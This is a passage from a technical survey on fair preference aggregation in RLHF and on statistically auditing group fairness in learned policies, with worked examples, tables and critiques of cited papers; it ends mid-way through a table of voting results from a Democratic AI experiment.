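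These differences probably overstate the method's benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering only for groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on equal groups. In a test of only 50 prompts, the same three groups gained about 8, 2 and 3 points over that baseline.

### When a minority supplies too little data

The max-min rule can protect a group only if the developer knows what the group wants. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) criticize MaxMin-RLHF for learning each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone. The error in the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has about ten times the error it would have with all 10,000. When they repeated the film-review test, MaxMin-RLHF brought the two groups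 close to parity only once the minority made up about 20% of users.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups judge answers by the same features but weight them differently:

r(answer) = w₁f₁(answer) + … + w_K f_K(answer).

The algorithm learns the features f from everyone's comparisons, and they might capture qualities such as correctness or brevity. Each group has its own weights w, which add up to 1, so a small group's data only have to determine a few weights instead of a whole reward model. Training again follows the max-min rule.

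Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for each group that depends on the total number of comparisons from all groups. The bound is too optimistic for a very small group. If a group supplied no comparisons, its weights could not be estimated from any amount of data from other groups.

They tested both methods on film reviews, school maths problems and single-turn dialogue, in which a model answers one message. In the first two tasks, calculated scores replaced human judgments. For film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted positive reviews and, to a lesser extent, short ones. For maths, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score on these two tasks. The last row is for a max-min policy trained on the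 groups' true rewards.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. In the maths task, separate rewards did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because shared features blur what is distinctive about a group that has enough data of its own. Chance in training may also explain some of the differences. For example, MaxMin-RLHF's maths score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority grew from 1% to 5%, although more data should have helped.

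The researchers gave both methods labels showing who belonged to which group. A developer without labels would first have to find the 1% group by clustering. The researchers also designed these two tasks so that the groups had something in common. Otherwise, SharedRep-RLHF would have no advantage over MaxMin-RLHF.

### Why comparisons hide strength of feeling

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that a model trained on pooled feedback can fail to serve people well even on average, because comparisons reveal which answer people prefer much better than how strongly they prefer it.

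In their model, each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer. The person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, and picks x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−b(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number b measures how reliably choices follow utility. At b = 5, someone who gets a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time, 49.3 points above chance. Someone whose utilities differ by only 0.2 picks the better one 73.1% of the time, 23.1 points above chance. A preference one-fifth as strong therefore has almost half as much influence on the data.

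Now suppose 31.9% of users get a utility of 1 from answer x and 0 from every other answer, while the other 68.1% get 0 from x and 0.2 from every other answer. At b = 5, the first group's strong preference for x and the second group's weak preference against it cancel out, so across all users, the two answers in any comparison are equally likely to be chosen. Yet x gives an average utility of 0.319, and any other answer gives 0.136. If there are many possible answers, no method can identify x from one comparison per user, so it will nearly always miss the best answer. The average utility of the best policy is then about 2.3 times what users get.

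The distortion of a training method is the largest value that this ratio can take. Making the weak preferences weaker and more common pushes the ratio in the example up towards

(b/2) × (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1).

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method using one comparison per user can guarantee a lower distortion. The formula gives a distortion of 1.31 at b = 2 and 2.53 at b = 5, so such a method can guarantee at most 76% and 39% of the highest average utility, respectively. For large b, the distortion grows like b/2.

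The guarantee therefore gets worse as people's choices become more reliable. Someone who always picks the better answer does so whether the difference is large or tiny, so their choices don't show how strongly they feel. Occasional mistakes do show this, because people make them more often when the difference is small.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. Without using the scores, it looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats, on average, in people's comparisons. Ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about b, roughly twice as high, even with no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. With such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with b.

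According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), Oko and colleagues proved this year that RLHF's distortion grows in proportion to b, rather than exponentially, if developers cap the fitted rewards and draw both answers in each comparison independently from the starting model.

Low distortion does not protect minorities because, as Wojtowicz and colleagues observe, Gölz and colleagues measure the loss in aggregate. In the example where users split 80% to 20%, if everyone cares equally, always giving x produces the highest average utility. The distortion is then 1, the ideal value, even though 20% of users never get the answer they want.

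### Learning answers for overlapping groups

Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to every group the developer names in advance. Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), trains a group-conditioned policy for one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. For each group, it keeps a mix of answers and a weight.

When a user arrives, the algorithm averages the mixes of all the user's groups, using the groups' weights. It draws one answer from this average and another at random from the rest, and asks the user to choose. It then moves the mix of each of the user's groups towards the chosen answer and away from the other, limiting how far each mix can move from the starting model. A group gains weight if its mix did better in the comparison than the average did, and loses weight if it did worse. The final policy is the average of the policies from every round.

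One comparison from a 50-year-old woman who works from home can therefore inform the mixes for women, for people over 45 and for home workers. Learning a separate policy for every combination of groups would leave most combinations with very little data. The number of comparisons GLHF needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, and is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users.

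With enough data, no fixed mix of answers beats the policy by much within any named group. Brodkey and colleagues prove that each group's distortion, measured against the best fixed mix for that group, then approaches a value no higher than the bound of Gölz and colleagues. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the policy is allowed to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. An earlier method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, reduces the largest training error of any group. Brodkey and colleagues object that a group with a smaller error may still be far from the best result it could get.

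This can take a lot of data. With four answers and six groups, one of which contains 14% of users, the paper's formula requires about 1.35 million comparisons to guarantee with 95% confidence that no fixed mix beats the policy in that group by more than 55% to 45%.

When groups overlap, a policy can also serve the whole population worse than it serves any of the groups. In one of Brodkey and colleagues' examples, three equally large sets of users all want answer A. One group contains the first and second sets, and another contains the second and third. If only the second set gets A, half of each group is satisfied, but only a third of all users are. Adding a group that contains everyone extends the guarantee to the whole population, but the guarantee still covers only the average.

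### The coffee test

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with low or middling coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. Each policy had to stay close to the starting policy, which served all four coffees equally often, so it could serve no coffee more than about 73% of the time.

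In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen kinds of people and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

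A distortion of 1.08 means the worst-served group got about 93% of what its own best fixed mix would have given it, compared with 78% at 1.28. For coffee, most of GLHF's advantage disappears when it is compared with no training. The two methods that learned one mix for everybody raised average utility but left several groups worse off than random coffees would have. When Brodkey and colleagues let the policies move further from the starting point, these two methods did even worse for their worst-off group, while GLHF improved slightly.

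The main coffee test used perfectly reliable choices, for which the theoretical bound is infinite, so GLHF's low distortion there does not confirm the theory. At b = 4, where the bound is finite, GLHF still had lower distortion than Nash learning (1.09 against 1.27). Brodkey and colleagues chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the population's, which favours methods that use group membership, and they did not compare GLHF with any other such method.

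### One answer for everyone or one for each group

Brodkey and colleagues give a simple example of how answering all users the same way can lower utility. Two types of user are equally common. One gets utility 1 from answer x and 0 from y, and the other gets the reverse. Any fixed mix of the two answers has an average utility of 0.5, and changing the mix only shifts utility from one type to the other. If the policy can depend on the user's type, everyone can get 1. The types then have no conflict over the policy, so the developer doesn't need a max-min rule or a vote.

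A group label only partly predicts what a person wants. Suppose 70% of young users want x and 30% want y, while older users have the opposite split. An even mix of x and y gives an average utility of 0.5, and a policy that gives x to the young and y to the old raises it to 0.7. But the 30% of each group with untypical tastes then get the wrong answer every time instead of half the time. The policy treats them according to a stereotype, and GLHF's guarantee allows this because it covers only group averages. People may also object to being given simpler explanations because of their age or sex, even if most of their group prefers them.

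Developers can avoid much of this by asking users what they prefer. GLHF can group users by any information the model has about them, including settings and custom instructions, so "people who asked for short answers" can be a group. A stated preference is usually a better guide than a demographic label, and the user can change it. In lending or hiring, conditioning answers on a protected characteristic may also be illegal.

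Some questions need the same answer for everyone. If one group prefers a false claim about a vaccine, a policy trained only on preferences will learn to give that group the claim. Two of the six answers about the sky were wrong, and GLHF could reject them only through the simulated users' low ratings. Other answers affect people besides the user. A town needs one evacuation notice, and helping a user harass a neighbour affects the neighbour. In such cases the developer has to combine the groups' rewards into one.

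### Comparing rules for a shared model

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four ways of combining rewards from different groups. In federated training, each group keeps its own data and sends the developer only a reward for each model output. Here the groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, and each country's reward came from a local model of its opinions. Gemma-2B, a small language model, had to predict how people would answer multiple-choice questions, and it could give only one prediction for all countries.

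The developer's server used the average, lowest or highest of the countries' rewards, or an adaptive combination that gives more weight to countries with poor past scores. The table shows results for one version of the task, in which the model ranked the options and received more reward for getting the top positions right. The fairness index is 1 when all countries get the same score.

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Lowest country's score |
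|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Lowest | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the highest average and the most equal scores, but the lowest-scoring country scored slightly higher under plain averaging. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule raised the lowest score to 0.61, but in their results 0.61 is the average.

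The adaptive rule often differs little from averaging, because it switches to a plain average whenever the fairness index reaches 0.9. For a single question, the index is 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the countries' scores divided by their mean, so the index reaches 0.9 even when the standard deviation is a third of the mean. In the versions of the task where the model predicted percentages, the index for the closeness of those percentages was about 0.99 under nearly every rule, so the adaptive rule would rarely have departed from the average.

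Training on the lowest reward did not raise the lowest country's score. The rule selects the lowest country separately for each question, so a country that does badly overall gets no extra weight on questions where another country does worse. MaxMin-RLHF instead selects the group with the lowest average over all questions. The differences between the four rules were also small, and Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that different countries' answers to these surveys may be relatively easy to reconcile.

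## Measuring whether a trained policy is fair

An audit should begin with each group's return, because the gap between groups alone, as published for the hospital simulation, doesn't show which groups gained or lost.

### What to report

The auditor needs each group's return with and without the fairness measure, the gap between groups, the worst-off group's return and the total return. The comparison should also include the policy being replaced, because the choice of baseline can change the verdict. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) used about 320,000 past records to train policies that choose when to remind patients to collect a prescription. The table shows the share of patients who responded. The figures for the two trained policies are estimates from those records.

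| Policy | Women | Men | Gap | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Trained without a fairness limit | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.765 |
| Trained with a fairness limit | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The fairness limit narrowed the gap from 7 points to 4 by raising men's rate two points and lowering women's by one. Compared with past practice, the gap didn't shrink, but both groups did better.

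The auditor should report the gap with its sign, as *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) recommends, so that readers can see which group the policy favours. If training produced a mixture of policies, the auditor should report these figures for each one.

### Sampling error

An auditor sees a limited number of episodes, so the measured gap differs from the true one by chance. If two groups' returns have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over n₁ and n₂ episodes, the 95% confidence interval is the measured gap plus or minus

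1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

Suppose both standard deviations are 5, and the auditor has 9,000 episodes for the majority and 100 for the minority. The interval is plus or minus 1.0. Extra majority episodes would hardly narrow it, because the minority's small sample accounts for 99% of the variance. Increasing the minority sample to 1,000 episodes would narrow it to plus or minus 0.33. In a simulator, the auditor can choose the split, and dividing the original 9,100 episodes equally between the groups would give plus or minus 0.21.

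*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan for groups of unequal size when a model makes yes-or-no predictions. Similar reasoning works for returns. The auditor in this example needs about 860 minority episodes, alongside the 9,000 majority episodes, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.5.

An auditor needs fewer episodes to compare a group's return before and after the fairness measure if both policies run from the same starting situations with the same random numbers. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.9, 100 pairs estimate the change to within 0.44, compared with 1.39 for separate runs.

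These calculations assume independent episodes. A thousand passengers in one simulated day share the same traffic, so the auditor should treat each day as one observation. The interval also applies to only one trained policy. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes studies in which changing only the random seed used in training greatly changed group fairness. Anyone judging a training method therefore needs several training runs.

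### Is the gap larger than the limit?

A gap can be real but small enough to accept. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance, instead of whether it differs from zero. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and the measured gap is 1.8. With 100 minority episodes, the interval runs from 0.8 to 2.8. It excludes 0, so there is a gap, but it includes 1, so the auditor can't say that the gap exceeds the tolerance. With 1,000 episodes, the interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.1, and the policy fails because the whole interval is above 1.

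Finding no violation does not prove that a policy is fair. A measured gap of 0.3 with 100 minority episodes is compatible with a true gap of 1.3. The auditor can declare the policy within the limit only if the whole interval lies between −1 and 1.

Tang and colleagues use a strict test for formal findings and more sensitive tests for early warning. In large samples under the settings they simulated, their most sensitive test wrongly flags about 13% of groups whose gap exactly equals the limit, compared with 5% for the strict test. It also flags 5% of groups well inside the limit, where the strict test flags almost none. An early warning therefore justifies collecting more data but not imposing a penalty.

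### Small groups and many groups

Some intersections of groups are so small that no result could count as evidence. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues call this a resolution limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) and calculate it for yes-or-no decisions. If a system refuses 30% of all applicants, a test at the 5% level detects a disadvantage to a group of ten only when the system refuses at least six of them. If it refuses half of all applicants, the threshold rises to nine.

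If a system refuses 90% of people overall, a two-sided 5% test cannot detect a disadvantage for a group with fewer than 35 members, even if the system refuses all of them. The chance of 35 refusals in a row at that rate is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the most the test allows in one direction. An auditor should list such groups as untestable, because counting them as fair would hide the lack of data.

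Searching through many groups has the opposite problem, since some will look badly treated by chance. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) offer two remedies. One widens the intervals until they are all correct at once with 95% probability. The method repeatedly resamples the audit data, recalculates every group's gap and records the largest error, adjusted for group size. It works for the average of almost any measure, so an auditor can apply it to returns. A simpler correction divides the 5% chance of error among the groups. With 58 groups of 100 episodes each, it widens the interval in the earlier example from plus or minus 1.0 to about 1.7.

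The other remedy limits the expected share of flags that are false. Cherian and Candès used it on 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, in data on 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending. They flagged groups whose members were wrongly rated high-risk at a rate more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) achieves this kind of control with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the p-values of m groups from smallest to largest, finds the last p-value that is at most its position times 10%/m, and flags every group up to that point. Suppose the three smallest of ten p-values are 0.004, 0.018 and 0.027, and the rest are at least 0.2. The first three cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so the auditor flags those three groups. Tang and colleagues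 prove that their version works for groups that don't overlap, so their proof doesn't cover an audit that tests both disabled people and disabled women.

### Estimating group returns from past records

Running a policy to audit it may be expensive, risky or unethical. Off-policy evaluation estimates its return from records of another policy's decisions. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes two basic approaches. One fits a model to the records and uses it to predict the new policy's return. The estimates are stable but carry over the model's errors. The other, importance sampling, weights each record by the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy took it. This avoids the model's errors, but the estimates can vary greatly.

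A doubly robust estimator combines the two. For each group, Guo and colleagues average this quantity over the group's records:

r̂(x, π(x)) + [π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)] × (r − r̂(x, a)).

Here x describes the person, a is the recorded action, r is its reward, r̂ is the model's prediction, π is the new policy and π_b is the old one. The first term is the model's estimate, and the second corrects it with the weighted records.

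Suppose a new policy sends every reminder in the evening, while the old policy sent half of the majority's reminders in the evening but only 2% of the minority's. Then 4,500 of 9,000 majority records match the new policy, but only 20 of 1,000 minority records do. Importance sampling gives each of those 20 a weight of 50, so a few unusual patients can strongly affect the minority's estimate. If the old policy never sent the minority evening reminders, importance sampling can't evaluate the new policy for that group, and the estimate depends on a model whose only data on evening reminders comes from the majority. Loan records also have selective labels, because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid.

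The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a record's weight, is a useful warning sign, and the auditor should report it for each group. In this example, it is 4,500 for the majority and 20 for the minority. It shrinks quickly when an episode contains many decisions. If the old policy had a 50% chance of taking the new policy's action at each of ten steps, only about one record in 1,000 would match at every step.

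*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 for a policy checked on 500 patients. One patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. An auditor would learn nothing about the policy's fairness by splitting such data by sex or age.

In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) measured these errors for one-off decisions about whom to treat. As the old policy's choices diverged from the new one's, the share of test settings in which importance sampling failed rose from 8% to 32%. Replacing the old policy's true probabilities with estimates raised the failure rate even more, from 6% to between 37% and 63%, and the effective sample size could become a misleading guide to the risk. Doubly robust estimates barely changed.

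A policy that never treats critical patients can even receive a high estimate, as *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) notes. Doctors rarely withheld treatment from such patients, so the records of those who died get almost no weight, and most of the negative rewards drop out of the estimate. The policy could then seem to serve a group with many critical patients well, even though it leaves those patients untreated.

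The auditor also shouldn't rely on the value estimates that a policy learned during training. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found that such estimates for stroke treatment were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate evaluation model. Rhee also warns against reading apparent differences by sex and age as demographic disparities, because they probably came from extrapolation.

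A service that expects audits can save the probability of every action and try alternative actions often enough in each group. If the old policy had sent 10% of the minority's reminders in the evening, the auditor would have 100 matching records instead of 20.

### Searching for unfair situations with FairTest

A policy with fair average returns may still be very unfair in particular situations. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for such situations in multi-agent systems. They count an episode as a fairness failure if Jain's index of the agents' total rewards is at or below a threshold, which they set at 0.67 or 0.80 depending on the game. The search works as follows:

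1. Run the trained policy from random starts to produce 7,500 candidate episodes.
2. Score each candidate by its predicted chance of being fair, using a model trained on earlier episodes, and by how close the agents were to choosing different actions. Near-ties matter because a small disturbance could change the decision.
3. Keep 1,500 candidates, giving priority to those that no other candidate beats on both scores.
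4. Create variants by altering the agents' positions and speeds partway through an episode and letting the policy continue, or by joining parts of two episodes that pass through similar situations.
5. Select the most promising episodes, now also using the measured index, and repeat for three generations.

The whole search runs three times. Wang and Xie tested it on three games, in which three agents cover landmarks, gather food or chase prey. They trained the agents with two algorithms, IQL, in which each agent learns separately, and QMIX, which trains them together. To measure coverage, they divided each game's possible situations into a grid and calculated the share of cells that the failures passed through.

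| Game and algorithm | Failures, random testing | Failures, FairTest | Coverage, random testing | Coverage, FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, IQL | 84 | 1,127 | 11.3% | 39.1% |
| Landmarks, QMIX | 96 | 1,055 | 13.1% | 44.1% |
| Food, IQL | 4,702 | 20,592 | 88.8% | 98.5% |
| Food, QMIX | 4,707 | 19,403 | 86.1% | 96.7% |
| Prey, IQL | 883 | 4,523 | 57.0% | 88.9% |
| Prey, QMIX | 433 | 1,931 | 45.4% | 82.1% |

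FairTest found 4 to 13 times as many failures as random testing, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Each method supposedly had 18,000 episodes, yet FairTest reported more than 18,000 failures in the food game, and its three pools of candidates alone would take 22,500 episodes. If the stated budget excludes these pools, FairTest used about 40,500 episodes. With that many episodes, random testing would have found 2.25 times as many failures at its measured rate, reducing FairTest's advantage to about 2 to 6 times.

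Random testing is still the better way to estimate how often a policy is unfair. With IQL, it found failures in 0.5% of landmark episodes and 26% of food episodes. FairTest is more useful for finding where a policy goes wrong, but its counts can't provide such rates because it seeks out failures and may create situations that never arise in use.

FairTest also measures equality among individual agents. To look for unfairness between social groups, an auditor could replace Jain's index with the gap between group returns. The gap in a single episode may be mostly due to chance, so the auditor would need to rerun the policy many times from each suspicious situation.

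### A gap closed by levelling down

The sign of levelling down is that the better-off group's return falls while the other group's stays the same or also falls. Guo and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, RobinHood, on a task where the policy guesses how recently people used drugs and earns a reward for each correct guess. The groups differed in education.

RobinHood cut the gap from 0.086 to 0.024, but the average reward fell from 0.526 to 0.137. So each group averaged at least 0.44 without RobinHood and at most about 0.16 with it, which is less than the 0.25 or so that each group got from random guessing. Guo and colleagues' method left a slightly larger gap of 0.033 but kept the average reward at 0.521.

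### A reward that does not track benefit

A policy can earn a high reward without helping people if the reward is a poor proxy for benefit. One sign of this is that the apparent improvement disappears when the auditor accounts for people's starting condition or measures the benefit directly.

Rhee studied drug treatment to prevent further strokes, using records of 44,894 Korean patients. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, which partly reflects how ill the patients were on arrival. With one version of this reward, the learned policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. After Rhee subtracted what the patients' initial condition predicted, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. A direct comparison of treatments showed no significant reduction in further strokes. The correction may remove some real benefit, up to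 27% by Rhee's cautious estimate.

The same problem can create a false gap between groups. If one group arrives sicker, its return will be lower even when treatment helps both groups equally. An auditor can check for this by measuring actual benefit in a sample from each group and seeing whether equal rewards correspond to equal benefits.

### Fairness that breaks when group shares change

Suppose a clinic has 200 patients and 100 appointments a week, and its policy reserves 20 appointments for the 40 patients who are migrants. Everyone then has a 50% chance of an appointment. The same policy stops being fair if the number of migrants rises to 80 and the total stays the same, because their chance falls to 25% while everyone else's rises to 67%.

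If the gap between groups grows beyond the limit when the auditor repeats the test with other plausible group shares, that is a sign that the policy's fairness depends on those shares. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a method by Giguere and colleagues that builds this check into training. The method trains a classifier on half the data, then uses the other half to calculate a cautious upper bound on unfairness for a stated range of group shares. If the bound is too high, it returns no classifier. For a policy that divides scarce places, the auditor has to rerun the simulation with the new shares, because reweighting the old results would not account for the extra competition.

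*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers the case where only the proportion of qualified people in each group changes. A fixed classifier's error rates then stay the same, but its acceptance rates for different groups can diverge. An auditor who relies on acceptance rates therefore needs to repeat the check more often than one who relies on error rates.

### A result that depends on the time horizon

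Suppose a training scheme gives group A a return of 5 every year, while group B gets 2 in the first year and 2 more each year after that.

| Years included | Group A, total | Group B, total | Gap, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | −5 |

An audit after four years would find perfect equality. A gap that changes size or direction with the horizon is the sign of trouble, so the auditor should calculate it for several horizons and choose the main one before seeing the results. If most people leave the training scheme after two years, the two-year gap is the one they experience. Alamdari and colleagues also allow checks tied to events instead of dates, such as one after every dozen doughnuts handed out.

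## Trying fair policies with people and in public services

An audit can establish what each group gets from a policy, but not whether the groups would accept it. Some researchers have gone beyond simulated populations in three ways. The first is to run a policy on records of real trips or patients, which can estimate what each group would gain but doesn't affect anyone. The second is an experiment in which people live under a policy for a short time, with small stakes, and can then vote on it. The third is a running service, which affects people's real lives. Researchers can see whether people keep using it, though some may do so even if they think it unfair, because they have no alternative.

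The heart transplant study combined a small survey with a replay of past transplant records.

### Replaying travel in Xi'an and Amsterdam

Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, trained an agent to draw a new transport line across a city grid. They divided the grid's cells into two to ten equal-sized groups by average house price. A group's reward is the percentage of its travel demand that the line satisfies. In the Xi'an test, the demand comes from a month of movements by 25 million mobile phones. In the Amsterdam test, they estimated demand from population density and distance because no such data existed.

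Instead of fixing a welfare rule in advance, the method looks for a short list of policies that pass a test called Lorenz dominance. The test sorts the groups' returns from smallest to largest and calculates running totals:

L = (J₍₁₎, J₍₁₎ + J₍₂₎, …, J₍₁₎ + … + J₍ₙ₎).

One policy Lorenz-dominates another if all its running totals are at least as large and at least one is larger. In the bus example, the running totals are 2 and 12 for T1, 4 and 11 for T2, 4.5 and 10 for T3, and 4 and 8 for T4. Only T4 is Lorenz-dominated, and Pareto dominance already excluded it. A fifth timetable that gave day commuters 3 and night workers 6 would pass the Pareto test, because night workers would do better under it than under any other. But its running totals would be 3 and 9, so T2 would Lorenz-dominate it.

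The list includes any policy that is best under generalised Gini welfare with positive, strictly decreasing weights, because that score is itself a weighted sum of the running totals:

(w₁ − w₂)L₁ + (w₂ − w₃)L₂ + … + wₙLₙ.

Officials can therefore see the options before they argue about the weights.

The "fairness guarantees" in the paper's title are weak, however. The last running total is the total return, so the test can never exclude a policy whose total is larger than every other policy's, no matter how unequal its returns are. Michailidis and colleagues give the example of a policy with returns of 8 and 0, which passes alongside one with returns of 3 and 4. To counter this, two versions of their algorithm steer training towards a more balanced target. A parameter λ can also loosen the test, from comparing running totals at λ = 0 to comparing only the sorted returns at λ = 1, which lets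 more policies pass.

The researchers compared their basic algorithm with a similar one that searches for every Pareto-optimal policy. The table shows the Gini index of the groups' returns, where 0 means equal returns.

| City and number of groups | Pareto method | Lorenz method |
|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, 2 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Xi'an, 10 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Amsterdam, 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Amsterdam, 10 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

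The Lorenz method gave more equal results in each case, but a single line can reduce inequality only to a limited extent. If a line served four of ten groups equally and the other six not at all, the index would be 0.6, about the same as the Lorenz method's result for Amsterdam.

This equality can narrow the choice of policies. With three groups in Xi'an, the Pareto method scored 0.93 on a measure of how wide a range of good options a list covers, and the Lorenz method scored 0.71. With ten groups, the Pareto method scored 0.00 and the Lorenz method 0.46. The Pareto method was then trying to learn more than sixty policies at once and apparently failed, while the Lorenz method's list stayed below ten, which is also easier for a city council to discuss.

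In their later metro paper, Michailidis and colleagues compare three rewards for five house-price groups: total demand satisfied, generalised Gini welfare, and demand satisfied for the group with the lowest house prices. The last differs from max-min because it favours the same group even if another ends up with less. As printed, the paper's formula for Gini welfare sorts groups from best-off to worst-off and gives the best-off group the largest weight, which is presumably a slip. The method stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network, which cut the number of training episodes by a factor of 18 on average, so a city can try several rules with less training.

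*Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) studies delays in fleets of self-driving vehicles, using real road networks and taxi demand. It finds that delays differ between areas, particularly by where trips start, and that these differences grow with demand. Inequality between long and short trips depends on the setting.

Such replays can show a district what it would gain from each option, but not whether its residents would accept a smaller gain so that another district could have more. The records also cover only trips that people already make. If the residents of a poor district don't apply for jobs across town because no train goes there, the trips they would have made don't count as unmet demand.

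### Voting on how to share money

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let people try different ways of sharing money and then vote on them. Four players met online for ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, which was 10 or less. Players could keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a policy divided it among them.

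The researchers compared their trained policy with three standard rules. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. A libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the share of their own coins that they contributed. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each poorer player contributes both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and the players end the round with these amounts:

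| Rule | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Strict egalitarian | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule is best for the poorer players in this round, but the richer player would earn more by contributing nothing. In an experiment with 756 people, richer players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer. Under the strict egalitarian rule, contributions fell over time because players could benefit from what others contributed without contributing themselves.

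Koster and colleagues trained their policy in simulation. They fitted neural networks to data from about 4,000 pilot participants to imitate how people contribute. The simulated players tended to vote for whichever policy paid them more relative to their starting coins. They then used reinforcement learning to search for a policy that would win the most votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The policy used only the current round's coins and contributions.

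New participants played ten rounds under the trained policy and ten under a rival policy, in varying order, and then voted between them. The chance that they would play four more paid rounds under a policy equalled that policy's share of the four votes. Under this voting rule, known as random dictatorship, nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

The trained policy won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule and 60.8% against the libertarian one. Koster and colleagues report 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule, but the counts in their preprint add up to 951 votes out of 1,768, or 53.8%. The larger denominator also matches the total number of participants. The preprint's supplement, in which Koster and colleagues break the votes down by starting coins, gives these shares for the trained policy:

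| Coins for each poorer player | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
| 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
| 10 (equal) | 71% | 60% | 65% |

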